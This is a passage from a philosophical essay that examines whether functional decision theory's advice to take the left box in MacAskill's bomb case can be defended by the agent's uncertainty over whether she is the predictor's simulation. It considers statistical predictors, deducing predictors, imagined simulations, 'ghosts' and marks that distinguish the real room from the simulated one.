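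- Left on seeing a bomb: g × D
- Right on seeing a bomb: g × $100

Right is better whenever D is more than $100. With the simulating predictor, taking Left carried little risk because someone who took Left found a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases. With this predictor, she finds one as often as anyone else in her group.

On the usual reading, FDT therefore recommends Right. Subjunctive dependence, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, excludes mere correlation. In their example, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Likewise, if the agent's function had given "Left", she would still be English and the bomb would still be there. CDT and EDT also recommend Right, so FDT gives no strange advice here that the simulation reply would need to defend.

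Past behaviour is a less clear case. If the predictor knows only that the agent pays her parking fines and avoids heights, FDT treats this like her nationality. But if the predictor once watched her choose between the same two boxes, her decision function produced the choice it saw. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent does not imagine her function giving different outputs for the same input on different days. So to the extent that the two occasions give her the same input, she should treat the old record as depending on her present choice, and she might take Left. The simulation reply could not justify this, because she remembers the earlier trial and knows she is not in it. She could be unsure which occasion she was facing only if the predictor had erased her memory.

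### What the defenders conceded

Several defenders of FDT accepted in 2019 that an FDT agent takes both boxes against a predictor that goes by nationality. One wrote under MacAskill's post that the agent's nationality, not her decision algorithm, determines what is in the boxes, so "of course" she should two-box. Vaniver, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who proposed the coin bet, distinguished features the agent can control from those she can't, such as being Scottish. If the predictor uses only features she can't control, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. A third commenter counted this in FDT's favour and would "be worried" if the theory recommended one-boxing here.

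Demski had suggested this answer to MacAskill in a comment on a draft. MacAskill replied that FDT then loses much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That is a fair reply to anyone who one-boxes simply because one-boxers end up rich, since they also end up rich when the predictor goes by group membership. It has less force against someone who one-boxes because she thinks her decision determines the prediction.

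Demski had some sympathy with MacAskill's concern and thought that FDT two-boxes more often than its supporters would like. But he suggested separating evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on her decision function. The version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, because she can already see the million. The version with Scots and English may be evidential but not functional, and Demski thought Yudkowsky and Soares would not want to one-box there.

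Demski also doubted that a group's behaviour is wholly independent of the agent's decision. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, that the agent is one of them, and that the tale helps explain why she two-boxes. If she supposes that she one-boxes, perhaps she should suppose that the other readers do too. He added that a 10% shift might not change the forecast.

In the bomb case, FDT's recommendation could depend on how evenly the group divides. Suppose 95% of the English take Right and 10% share the agent's reason for doing so. If she supposes that her function gives "Left", the share taking Right falls to 85%, and the predictor still places the bomb. But if only 55% take Right, the share falls to 45% and the predictor leaves the box empty, so FDT could recommend Left. Such an even division is unlikely when people can see a live bomb, and even then the simulation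 reply would not help, because she knows which English person she is.

### How accurate such a predictor can be

Neal describes a predictor of this kind that someone with enough money and few scruples could build today:

1. It sorts people by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, whether they have taken a philosophy course, whether they are shorter than 180 cm and whether their brain volume is above 1,300 cm³. Four such facts give 16 categories.
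2. It tells a sample of people, falsely, that they face a predictor with a proven accuracy, and records how many in each category take one box. Asking them a hypothetical question would be less reliable.
3. It checks whether these shares would allow the accuracy it claimed. If not, it tries a new sample with a different claim, until it finds one that it can make true.
4. It then forecasts by category, partly at random, so that it is right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers.

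In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It then correctly predicts about 77% of each group. In another example, 90% of people never take one box, the other 10% take one box 40% of the time, and the accuracy reaches 94%.

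Neal made up these shares to illustrate the method. The experimental evidence he cites is slight. In 1992 the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers about prisoner's dilemmas and predicted their choice of boxes. There was no such program, and only about a dollar was at stake, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

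A defender of the simulation reply could appeal to the trial run in step 2. People in the sample believe they face a finished predictor, but their choices help set its later forecasts, so an agent might wonder whether she is one of them. However, one choice in a large sample will rarely change the forecast for a category, and the people who would benefit are strangers, not a copy of her.

Even 94% accuracy is far below what MacAskill stipulated, and too low to make Left attractive in the bomb case. Suppose the forecast did depend on the agent's decision function. At 77% accuracy, a Left-taker would find a bomb 23% of the time, and FDT would favour Left only if burning to death were no worse than losing about $335. At 94%, the limit would be about $1,600. A predictor could easily be right more often overall by forecasting Right for everyone, since almost everyone who sees a bomb takes Right,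 but it would be wrong about every Left-taker.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal's 77% predictor also shows why the wealth of one-boxers is a poor reason to imitate them. His figures imply these average winnings:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Large category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | About $770,000 | About $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better by $1,000 within each category, yet one-boxers do far better overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 73% of one-boxers belong to the small category, where every box is full, while 89% of two-boxers belong to the large one. Taking one box does not move anyone into the small category. In the example with 94% accuracy, two-boxers get 60% of the full boxes.

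EDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent knows. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and an EDT agent also takes both boxes. Neal points out that this is no longer a true Newcomb problem. If she doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on a gene she hasn't been tested for, her choice is evidence about the forecast and EDT favours one-boxing.

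Neal argues for two-boxing in that case too, starting from a simpler problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for every adult in Toronto. It fills everyone's opaque box if most Torontonians would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Participants know that 80% of the city would make the same choice, but not which choice. An EDT agent who considers herself typical is 80% confident that the majority would choose as she does, so she takes one box. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

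The links between an agent's choice and the forecast are harder to picture when the predictor goes by categories. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor may be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores, any of which might correlate with how people reason about boxes. The agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes whichever link is real, so Neal concludes that she should take both even if she doesn't know the link.

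The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. He argues that an agent who doesn't know the common cause faces a different problem from one who does, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only if she doesn't know the cause. This is a serious defense of EDT in Newcomb's problem, but it makes no difference in the bomb case, where the agent can see what the predictor forecast.

### Where the advice changes

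If FDT recommends Right against a predictor that checks passports and Left against one that runs a faithful simulation, its advice must change somewhere between them. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls this an implausible discontinuity. He imagines a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, that makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to be in the box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose someone inspects the condition and fills the box accordingly. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing in this case, and asks why it should matter that the influence now passes through another agent, who may barely understand what she is doing. He also imagines a series of cases in which the condition gradually becomes more like a predictor, so that at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

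Vaniver denied that adding someone who checks for the condition changes the advice. The condition does not depend on the agent's decision, so the FDT agent still takes both boxes. That seems right, since a person who fills the boxes after checking for a lesion is predicting by group membership. But Vaniver's point does not address the gradual series.

Defenders replied that decisions often change abruptly when the facts change smoothly. Vaniver gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels. If the price of one rises in tiny steps, at some step the traveller switches to the other. Another commenter imagined an agent who is unsure whether she faces Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion, and whose best act changes at some probability. Demski added that decisions under CDT also change abruptly when an agent is unsure about the causal structure of her problem.

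These examples don't fully answer MacAskill. At the price where the traveller switches, the two hotels are equally good, so it hardly matters which she picks. But if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the acts in MacAskill's series are never close to equally good. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the critical step, and if the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing is better by about $999,000 just after it. A tiny physical change doesn't seem enough to explain such a large difference in value.

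The defenders' answer works better if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, and in Demski's fairy-tale example only part of the group changes with the agent. The values could then change smoothly, as they do with the hotels. But FDT has no general method for determining the degree of dependence in each case. Demski replied that CDT likewise takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He suspected that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact copy of itself would more easily infer that it controls the copy than that the two are causally separate. That may be true of exact copies, but MacAskill's objection concerns the cases in between, and neither Demski nor Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test for those.

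This gap matters much more in the bomb case than in Newcomb's problem. Let c be the agent's probability, before she looks into any box, that the forecast depends on her decision function, and suppose the predictor almost never errs when it does. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent one-boxes if c is above 0.1%. In the bomb case, suppose the predictor places the bomb in Left whenever the forecast does not depend on her. Left has an expected loss of about (1 − c) × D, where D is the loss if the bomb goes off. If D is $10 million, she should plan to take Left only if c is above 99.999%. So an FDT agent with even a slight suspicion that the predictor only checked her passport should take Right.

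## A predictor that models the agent closely without running it

A predictor that runs no copy of the agent could still make a forecast that depends on her decision, unlike one that goes by nationality. In 2025 a commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* described such a predictor by changing a few words of MacAskill's story. This predictor works "by carefully analysing your brain in order to deduce what you would do" instead of running a simulation, and it still errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. This is the hardest version for the simulation reply, because the agent has no reason to think that a copy of her faced the boxes.

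### Left without a copy

FDT's argument for Left is the same here. The predictor deduces what the agent's decision function gives when she sees a bomb. If the function gave Left, a competent predictor would have deduced "Left" and the box would be empty. The post compares this to predicting a calculator's answer by working out the sum oneself, without copying the calculator's circuits. If e is again the chance of an error and D the loss from burning to death, the expected loss is eD for Left and about $100 for Right.

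The simulation reply fails here because the predictor runs no copy of the agent. She knows she is real, so taking Left would burn her and save nobody. Guaranteed Payoffs applies to her, and CDT recommends Right. EDT could favour Left when the agent's choice was evidence about what her copy did, but without a copy, and with the bomb already in view, it recommends Right too. Against a predictor that checks passports, neither FDT nor the reply gave her a reason to take Left. Here FDT still recommends Left, and the reply doesn't justify that recommendation.

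One reader answered the commenter by denying that FDT says Left, arguing that the possibility of notes adds more decision functions to compare. But that argument is about notes and applies equally to a predictor that runs simulations. Bomb\*, a 2026 rewriting of the case as a problem about commitments, has no note and does not specify how its predictor works. An agent who takes Right spends a few hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. The author writes out the agent's thoughts during the last hour or so before the agent takes Left and burns. The agent wonders whether the predictor made a mistake and what an earlier self would have committed to, but never considers being a simulation.

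Other people sympathetic to FDT also keep the two ideas apart. When a reader of the 2025 post asked whether FDT needs the thought that you may be in a simulation, another replied that this was "a separate issue entirely". The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* is a discussion between people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One participant had heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus "a theory of anthropics", a view about how to reason about which observer you are. The participant found a separate name for the FDT part useful because it let people assess the two claims separately.

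Commenters in the 2019 thread under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* disagreed about this case. The commenter who recommended Left only against a predictor that simulates you compared facing any other predictor to waking up in the middle of Parfit's desert story, after the driver has already decided to save you. This is a strange comparison for a defender of FDT, because an FDT agent pays the driver even after reaching town. The same comment accepted that one-boxing makes sense in some cases where the predictor only "looks at your algorithm". If looking is enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough to justify taking Left in the bomb case.

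Vaniver, in the same thread, was more consistent. He saw a simulation as "just a realistic way" to make the forecast depend on the decision, and thought FDT could handle any other realistic way. He thought the hard part was turning a story in English into a diagram of what depends on what. Someone who holds this view can recommend Left against the deducing predictor, but the agent then knows that she is real and about to burn, so the only defence left is the ex ante one.

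### If she doesn't know the method

The 2025 commenter thought that Right was obviously better "unless you think she [the predictor] almost certainly ran a faithful simulation". To work out how sure the agent has to be, suppose she cares about the real person as much as about herself. Let s be her probability, before she looks into the boxes, that the predictor ran a simulation and showed it a bomb. Otherwise, the predictor deduced her choice without a copy. Let q again be her probability of being a Left-taker.

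If she is a thirder, she gives weight s × q to being a simulation whose counterpart is a Left-taker, in which case taking Left can save the counterpart's life. Leaving out errors, she gives weight 1 − q to being real, since only Right-takers find real bombs, and in that case taking Left kills her. The $100 hardly matters when D is $10 million, so Left is better if s × q is greater than 1 − q, that is, if q exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + s). For a halfer, q has to exceed (2 − s) ÷ (2 + s).

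| Probability that the predictor ran a simulation | How sure a thirder must be that she takes Left | How sure a halfer must be |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 0% | No level is enough | No level is enough |

Near-certainty about the simulation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to justify taking Left. An agent who is sure of the simulation should still take Right if she expected to take Right. An agent who is completely sure that she takes Left needs only a credence above about 10⁻²⁴ that there is a simulation, because she meets a real bomb only when the predictor errs.

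In the commenter's version, though, the agent knows there was no simulation, and no amount of confidence about who she is helps. Defenders of the reply must argue that such a predictor is impossible, or that the agent should doubt who she is even if no copy of her was run.

### Whether such accuracy requires a simulation

Neal argues that predicting an agent very accurately requires simulating her, at least if she is human. A predictor that is right about 99.99% of the time would need detailed data about the participant's brain, and those data would differ so much from anyone else's that statistical patterns in earlier participants wouldn't help. It would also have to work through her thoughts and surroundings in detail, because some people's choices depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. On this view, "deducing what you would do" amounts to simulating you, and an agent could infer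 the simulation from the predictor's accuracy alone, because nothing else would explain it.

The argument that a predictor must simulate the agent is plausible for someone who spends an afternoon wavering between one box and two. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* claims only that the choice must be hard to predict "for at least some people". In the bomb case, though, a stray memory will rarely make anyone choose the bomb to save $100, so predicting Right for most people takes very little data. A useful predictor also has to recognise the few people who would take Left. If such a person has accepted an argument for Left and never wavers, the predictor may need to know only the argument and how firmly she holds to it. For people who might lose their nerve at the last moment, it would probably need something like a simulation.

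MacAskill's error rate doesn't help the reply either. As Neal concedes, even a conscious simulation might sometimes choose differently from the original. If so, a simulation of a human also can't reach one error in a trillion trillion. Someone who accepts that figure for the sake of the story can't reject the deducing predictor as unrealistic. A much worse predictor would still pose the problem, since at D = $10 million FDT favours Left whenever the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 99.99% accuracy, Left would have an expected loss of $1,000, so FDT would recommend Right.

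The claim is false for a simple agent. A program could respond to seeing a bomb by adding up the first million odd numbers and taking Left if the total is a perfect square. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so a predictor who knows this can prove in one line that the program takes Left, while the program has to do a million additions. If the program instead took Left only when the total was odd, the same formula would show that it takes Right, because a million squared is even. The forecast is as reliable as arithmetic and changes with the program's rule, but the predictor never runs the program.

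A reader of the 2025 post wondered whether such predictions run into the halting problem, the result that no single method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Another reader answered that the problem doesn't arise for an agent who is sure to decide within a bounded time, even a million years. That is correct, but the bound guarantees only that the predictor can get the answer by running the agent until the time is up. Although no shortcut works for every program, the predictor needs only a shortcut that works for this agent.

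An agent who follows FDT reliably may be easy to predict without a simulation. If the predictor knows that she follows the theory and roughly how much she values her life, it can compare eD with $100 on paper and predict "Left". In one sense the predictor has then carried out the decisive part of her reasoning. FDT requires only that this calculation occur twice, so it treats the forecast as dependent on her. But the simulation reply requires someone else to have been in her situation, and nobody saw a bomb or feared burning during the predictor's calculation.

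### Whether an accurate model must be conscious

A commenter in the 2019 thread foresaw this difficulty for the reply. The commenter suggested that a defender could posit that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious, whether or not it is a simulation, but gave no argument for this claim.

Whether a functionalist should call the predictor's model conscious depends on what the model has to get right. A model can predict one choice between two boxes without having a mind. A close friend may be certain that the agent would never touch a live bomb, and this belief doesn't create a second agent. But a functionalist has good reason to call a model conscious if it is right about everything the agent would think, feel and remember. Predicting Aaronson's chooser, who counts the letters in a childhood memory, might require a model like that. MacAskill's predictor has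 to get only one word right, and for many agents it could do so with a far less detailed model.

Even if the predictor's model were conscious, that wouldn't be enough to make the agent doubt who she is. The long-dead predictor may have been a person, who would have been conscious while studying the agent's brain. But the agent can tell that she isn't having the experience of studying someone's brain. To create that doubt, a model needs experiences that she can't distinguish from her own, including seeing the bomb. A model with those experiences is a simulation, even if it isn't called one. This suggestion therefore helps only if accurate prediction requires a simulation, and that claim fails for simple agents.

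### Identifying with the prediction

Cooper and colleagues make the bolder suggestion that even if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent, perhaps she should think that she might be an entity in the predictor's mind. One justification they mention is that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. The agent knows that the prediction will match her act, so perhaps she should treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself.

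To get probabilities out of this idea, they replace the dependence between two parties with imagined simulations:

1. Describe how likely the other party is to do something, given the agent's own probability p of doing it.
2. Find a number of imagined runs of the agent, and a rule for responding to them, that would produce the same relationship.
3. Count each run as someone the agent might be, and divide her belief by thirding.
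4. Let her choose by CDT.

Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her forgetful twin Theodora, who decides twice. A single defection by Theodora counts as defecting. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating always costs Dorothea 2, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

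F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This makes Theodora the more indecisive twin, since she cooperates a sixth of the time even if Dorothea never does, and five sixths of the time if Dorothea always does. Theodora would cooperate at the same rates if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. A majority of the three simulations cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability (5/6)(3p² − 2p³) + (1/6)(1 − 3p² + 2p³), which is exactly F(p).

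With six simulations and one Dorothea, she again has one chance in seven of being herself. If she is one of the six, her cooperating matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that occasion by 2/3. This is worth 3 to Dorothea, provided that Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion. The expected advantage of cooperating is

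(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

If p is 0 or 1, the simulations always agree and cooperating is worse by 2/7. The advantage of cooperating is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. CDT therefore allows the best policy, p ≈ 0.88, although Theodora has never simulated anybody.

### Whether imagined simulations are evidence

The problem doesn't specify the number of simulations. As Cooper and colleagues point out, one can always add another and ignore its result. If Theodora runs four simulations on each occasion and ignores one, Dorothea's chance of being herself falls from 1/7 to 1/9. With enough ignored simulations, that chance gets arbitrarily close to zero. CDT's advice stays the same, because an ignored simulation has no effect.

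A second version of the example makes this plainer. Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations gives a square root, so the paper tries other approaches, all of which allow the best policy, cooperating for certain. They give Dorothea very different probabilities of being herself:

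| Approach | Her probability of being herself |
|---|---|
| Approximate the square root with N simulations on each occasion | 1 ÷ (2N + 1), which shrinks towards 0 |
| Use simulations that fit only small departures from always cooperating | 1/3 |
| Weight each party by how strongly it responds to her policy, without simulations | 1/6 |

If Dorothea wants to know whether she is Dorothea, these beliefs can't all be right, and nothing about her situation favours one of them. The paper doesn't claim otherwise. It is about whether CDT can justify the best policy given suitable beliefs, so any beliefs that work will do. A defender of the simulation reply needs more, because the agent facing the bomb is supposed to take Left on the grounds that she may not be real. If the only reason to think so is that somebody chose a convenient model, she has no independent reason to doubt that taking Left will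 burn her.

Functionalists about the mind care about how a system works inside, not only about its output in a single case, so a correct prediction isn't enough to make the predictor a copy of the agent. Suppose a program chooses "Left" by adding a million odd numbers, and a predictor deduces that choice with a one-line proof. The two agree on the output but share almost no inner steps. If the predictor only deduces the agent's choice and writes it in a notebook, the written word matches what she does but has nothing else in common with her.

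Even an agent who accepts the identification gets no further than she did with a real simulation. With one imagined simulation in the bomb case, Left and Right are again both stable. Adding 98 simulations that also see a bomb but that the predictor ignores reduces a Right-taker's chance of being real from 1/2 to 1/100, but she still shouldn't switch to Left. If D is $10 million, switching would cost her an expected $99,998, because only one of the 99 simulations affects the boxes, and switching in that one would save her counterpart only $100.

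### Predictors that read probabilities

A predictor that analyses a brain might learn how likely the agent is to take Left, instead of observing a single choice. Cooper and colleagues considered and rejected letting the agent identify with a predictor that reads her probabilities directly. In their example, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it puts $3 in the other. If it expects her to take neither, it puts the $3 in one at random, and if it expects her to randomise, it leaves both empty. Ex ante, she does best to buy a box about 5% of the time and to choose one, say box 1, nearly four times as often as the other.

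Suppose she follows that policy but thinks she may be the predictor's reading of her. If she is the reading, she wants the result to be "box 2", so that the money goes into box 1, where she usually looks. If she is the real agent, box 2 is very slightly more likely to hold the money. Either way she should move to box 2, so the best policy is unstable. It becomes stable again if she imagines four separate simulations that have to agree. In this problem, she therefore reaches the right answer by imagining repeated runs that never happen, and the wrong one by taking the more literal view that the predictor works by analysis.

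Such a predictor could also place a bomb in Left unless the agent is certain to take Left. An agent who would take Left 99.9999% of the time would then always find a bomb there and nearly always burn, while an agent certain to take Left would find the box empty. No fixed number of imagined runs can reproduce this jump between near-certainty and certainty, because an agent whose probability of taking Left is close enough to 100% will almost always take Left in all of them.

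The paper's methods all require the dependence to be continuous, without such jumps. It also proves that the limit goes deeper than these methods. The proof concerns rules for assigning beliefs about who you are that meet two conditions:

- If the problem contains an exact copy of the agent that has some chance of existing, she gives some probability to being that copy, and treats each act of hers as making the same act by the copy more likely.
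- She gives no probability to being in a position that can't arise under her policy.

At least one problem with a discontinuous dependence has a single best policy ex ante that CDT rejects under every rule of this kind. The theorem doesn't establish that the abrupt bomb predictor is such a problem. It also doesn't affect MacAskill's original case, because his agent doesn't randomise and one imagined simulation can stand in for any forecast of Left or Right. But it does mean that a defender of FDT's advice can't claim that whenever a forecast depends on the agent, some reasonable belief about who she is will lead a CDT agent to the best policy.

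### Being inside a hypothetical

The most radical proposal, in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* (2022) by the pseudonymous writer eva, doesn't require the predictor to run a copy of the agent at all. It defines a "philosophical ghost" as something that has experiences without physically existing, such as a character in a story or the person a predictor imagines. On this view, the agent might be a ghost even if the predictor only makes a crude deduction about her. A ghost's choice has ordinary causal effects, because the predictor fills the boxes according to what the imagined person does. So an agent who thinks she may be a ghost can arrive at much of FDT's advice while reasoning like a CDT agent.

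The agent would find it very hard to rule out that she is a ghost, a person the predictor only imagines. The detail of her experience would not prove that she is real, because a crude model may have a fixed answer of "yes" to the question of whether it notices details. A secret password in her head would not prove it either, because the imagined person may have a different password and draw the same conclusion from it. Any argument that she is real would also convince her ghost, mistakenly, that it is real.

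The weak point of the simulation reply here is its assumption that someone exists to hold the mistaken belief. Suppose the predictor writes in a notebook, "She sees a bomb and is sure that she is real." The sentence describes a mistaken belief, but it doesn't follow that anyone holds it. A commenter raised a similar objection, calling it dubious to give ghosts an inner life. The answer was that ghosts need only believe that they have experiences, so the agent's own belief that she has them proves nothing. This answer requires giving up Descartes' argument that whoever thinks must exist, which eva accepts.

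eva also claims that it doesn't matter how faint a ghost is, provided that its share of reality isn't zero, because its choices have fully real consequences. That is too strong even for Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent who puts her chance of being the ghost below about 0.1% should take both boxes. In the bomb case it is true only of someone already sure that she takes Left. Everyone else faces the calculation for an agent who is unsure of the predictor's method, with the ghost's weight relative to a real person in place of s. If a ghost counts for a hundredth of a person, a thirder has to be more than 99% sure of being a Left-taker before Left is the better choice.

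Another commenter asked which processes contain ghosts. A rock or a calculator presumably contains none, but two chimpanzees fighting over a banana reason a little like two governments at war, so perhaps they contain a faint ghost of the governments. The commenter thought this was the same as asking which processes are logically connected with us. Anyone applying FDT already has to answer that question to decide which forecasts depend on the agent's decision function. The commenter who doubted the ghosts' inner life said the proposal restated the idea that we should act as if choosing the output of a computation, and eva agreed that it was a variant of that idea with a different justification. If so, an agent who has rejected FDT's reasoning in the bomb case is unlikely to find this version more persuasive.

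## An agent who is told it is not the simulation

A critic of functional decision theory can accept that the predictor runs a faithful simulation that sees a bomb in Left, and stipulate that the agent in front of the physical boxes knows she isn't the simulation. The simulation reply depends on her being unsure which she is, so it no longer works, and Guaranteed Payoffs applies to her again. Whether the critic may stipulate this depends on how the agent is supposed to know it.

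### Certainty, a mark and consciousness

The simplest option is to stipulate that she is certain, as MacAskill does in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If her evidence has credence 1, as he suggests, and includes the fact that this bomb will burn her, she can't also think she may be a simulation.

CDT also recommends Right to an agent who is only nearly certain that she is real. Suppose she cares about the real person as much as about herself and expects her copy to take Left, the expectation most favourable to Left. If burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, CDT recommends Right whenever her credence in being real is above about one half.

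Alternatively, the critic can make the real room look different from the simulated one. Suppose the real room has a blue dot on the wall, the simulated room has none, and the agent knows this.

Bentham's Bulldog relies instead on his stipulation that he is conscious and the simulated algorithm isn't.

These stipulations put the copy in different positions. If the agent is certain that she is not the simulation, a faithful copy of her is equally certain. A copy in a room without a dot doesn't see what the agent sees. An unconscious copy has no experiences, but it may still process the same information and give the same answers.

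### The defenders' dilemma

In comments on the essay, defenders of FDT answered the point about consciousness by asking whether being real makes any difference to the agent's reasoning. Their answer applies to the other stipulations too.

- If it does, the copy lacks something that she reasons from. The forecast then no longer depends on her choice, and FDT may recommend Right.
- If it doesn't, the copy goes through the same reasoning, becomes just as certain that it is real, and is wrong.

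One defender explained this by comparing the agent to a program. If her procedure has an input called "is conscious", a competent predictor sets that input to "true" for the copy as well. Bentham's Bulldog objected that a conscious machine and an unconscious one can run the same algorithm, such as the same method of sorting a list. The defender agreed, but replied that an unconscious copy can still receive "true" as its input.

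Another reader pointed out that human imagination is a simple kind of simulation. The reader could predict Bentham's Bulldog's choice in Newcomb's problem by reading what he has published and imagining his thoughts. Now that the essay is public, the imagined Bentham's Bulldog first insists that he is conscious and therefore not a simulation. He then takes both boxes, so the real Bentham's Bulldog loses the prize.

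The disagreement matters even more in a second example from the essay. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. It wakes you only if it predicts you would, and its predictions are 99.9% accurate. Bentham's Bulldog thinks cutting off the leg would be crazy, because after thirty years you are already 100% certain to be awake. A defender replied that the simulated agent "knows" this just as well as the real one.

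The simulation reply works better here than in the bomb case. Suppose the simulation stops before the cut, and the agent cares about the real person as much as about herself. Someone who would cut off her leg has about an even chance of being real. Under CDT, she should keep to that policy if waking is worth more than twice as much as the leg, and not just more than the leg, because her real counterpart will lose a leg too. Someone who wouldn't cut it off almost never wakes in reality, so if she finds herself deciding, she is almost certainly simulated and should switch to cutting. Cutting is therefore the only stable policy, much as one-boxing is in Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog has to answer this causal argument for cutting off the leg unless he can stipulate that the agent knows she is awake.

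### If she uses the mark

Return to the bomb and suppose that the blue dot is honest, so that only the real agent sees it. The agent can now plan one response to a bomb with the dot and another to a bomb without it. The forecast depends only on what she does without the dot, because that is the scene the copy faces. With the predictor misreading one simulation in a trillion trillion and burning to death again as bad as losing $10 million, her possible policies have these expected losses:

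| What she does on seeing a bomb | Only the real room has the dot | Both rooms have the dot |
|---|---|---|
| Left, with or without the dot | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars |
| Left without the dot, Right with it | 10⁻²² dollars | $100 |
| Right without the dot, Left with it | About $10 million | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars |
| Right, with or without the dot | $100 | $100 |

If the dot reliably shows that the agent is not the simulation, the best policy is to take Left without the dot and Right with it. Under FDT, an agent who sees the dot and a bomb should therefore pay the $100. MacAskill also thinks she should do this, so the example no longer counts against FDT.

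A CDT agent who cares about the real person reaches the same policy. The copy sees no dot, so she knows that she is simulated and that taking Left will save her counterpart $100 without hurting anyone. The real agent sees the dot and avoids any bomb. Without a dot, a CDT agent had two stable policies and could get stuck with the worse one. A reliable dot leaves her with only one, so she does better when she knows whether she is simulated.

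The defender who described the "is conscious" input also claimed that a copy without the agent's information makes an inaccurate simulation, which is sometimes true. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box without the dot and both boxes with it collects $1,001,000, and a predictor that leaves out the dot is wrong about her every time. But in the bomb case, someone who takes Left despite a bomb only when there is no dot normally finds the real Left box empty and takes it, as predicted. A selfish agent might take Right in both rooms, in the real one to save her life and in the simulated one because she doesn't care what happens. The predictor is right about her too. So leaving out the mark stops the forecast from depending on how the agent responds to it, but doesn't always make the forecast less accurate.

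### If the predictor fakes the mark

To learn how the agent would respond to the dot, the predictor has to show the copy a dot as well. The copy then wrongly concludes that she is real. FDT again recommends Left, since the forecast now depends on what the agent does when she sees the dot.

An agent who isn't sure whether the predictor fakes dots can compare the first two policies in the table. Taking Right when she sees the dot spares her a tiny risk of burning if the dot is genuine, and costs her $100 if it is fake. An FDT agent should therefore ignore the dot and take Left if the probability of a fake is above about 10⁻¹⁹, or one in ten billion billion. So a defender who says FDT recommends Right in the marked room is assuming the agent is almost certain that the dot is genuine.

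Seeing a bomb as well as the dot should make her suspect that the dot is fake. Suppose she would take Left without a dot, as both FDT and CDT advise if the dot is genuine and she cares about the real person. Her copy then takes Left, so the real agent sees a bomb and a genuine dot only if the predictor errs, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases. If the predictor fakes dots, however, the copy sees a dot and a bomb every time. Unless she already thought fakery about as unlikely as such an error, she should conclude that the dot is fake. She is then as unsure whether she is the copy as she would be without a dot. This doesn't oblige her to take Left, because under that uncertainty both policies are stable again.

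The critic therefore has to stipulate that the agent also knows the dot is accurate. The agent can't learn this from anything in the room, since the predictor could show the same thing to the copy. The critic is then stipulating that the agent is certain she isn't the copy, not just that she sees a dot.

Being certain that it is not the simulation is a poor habit for an agent whose copy is equally certain. Among agents who see a bomb, that belief is false for about half of those who take Right and nearly all of those who take Left.

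### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

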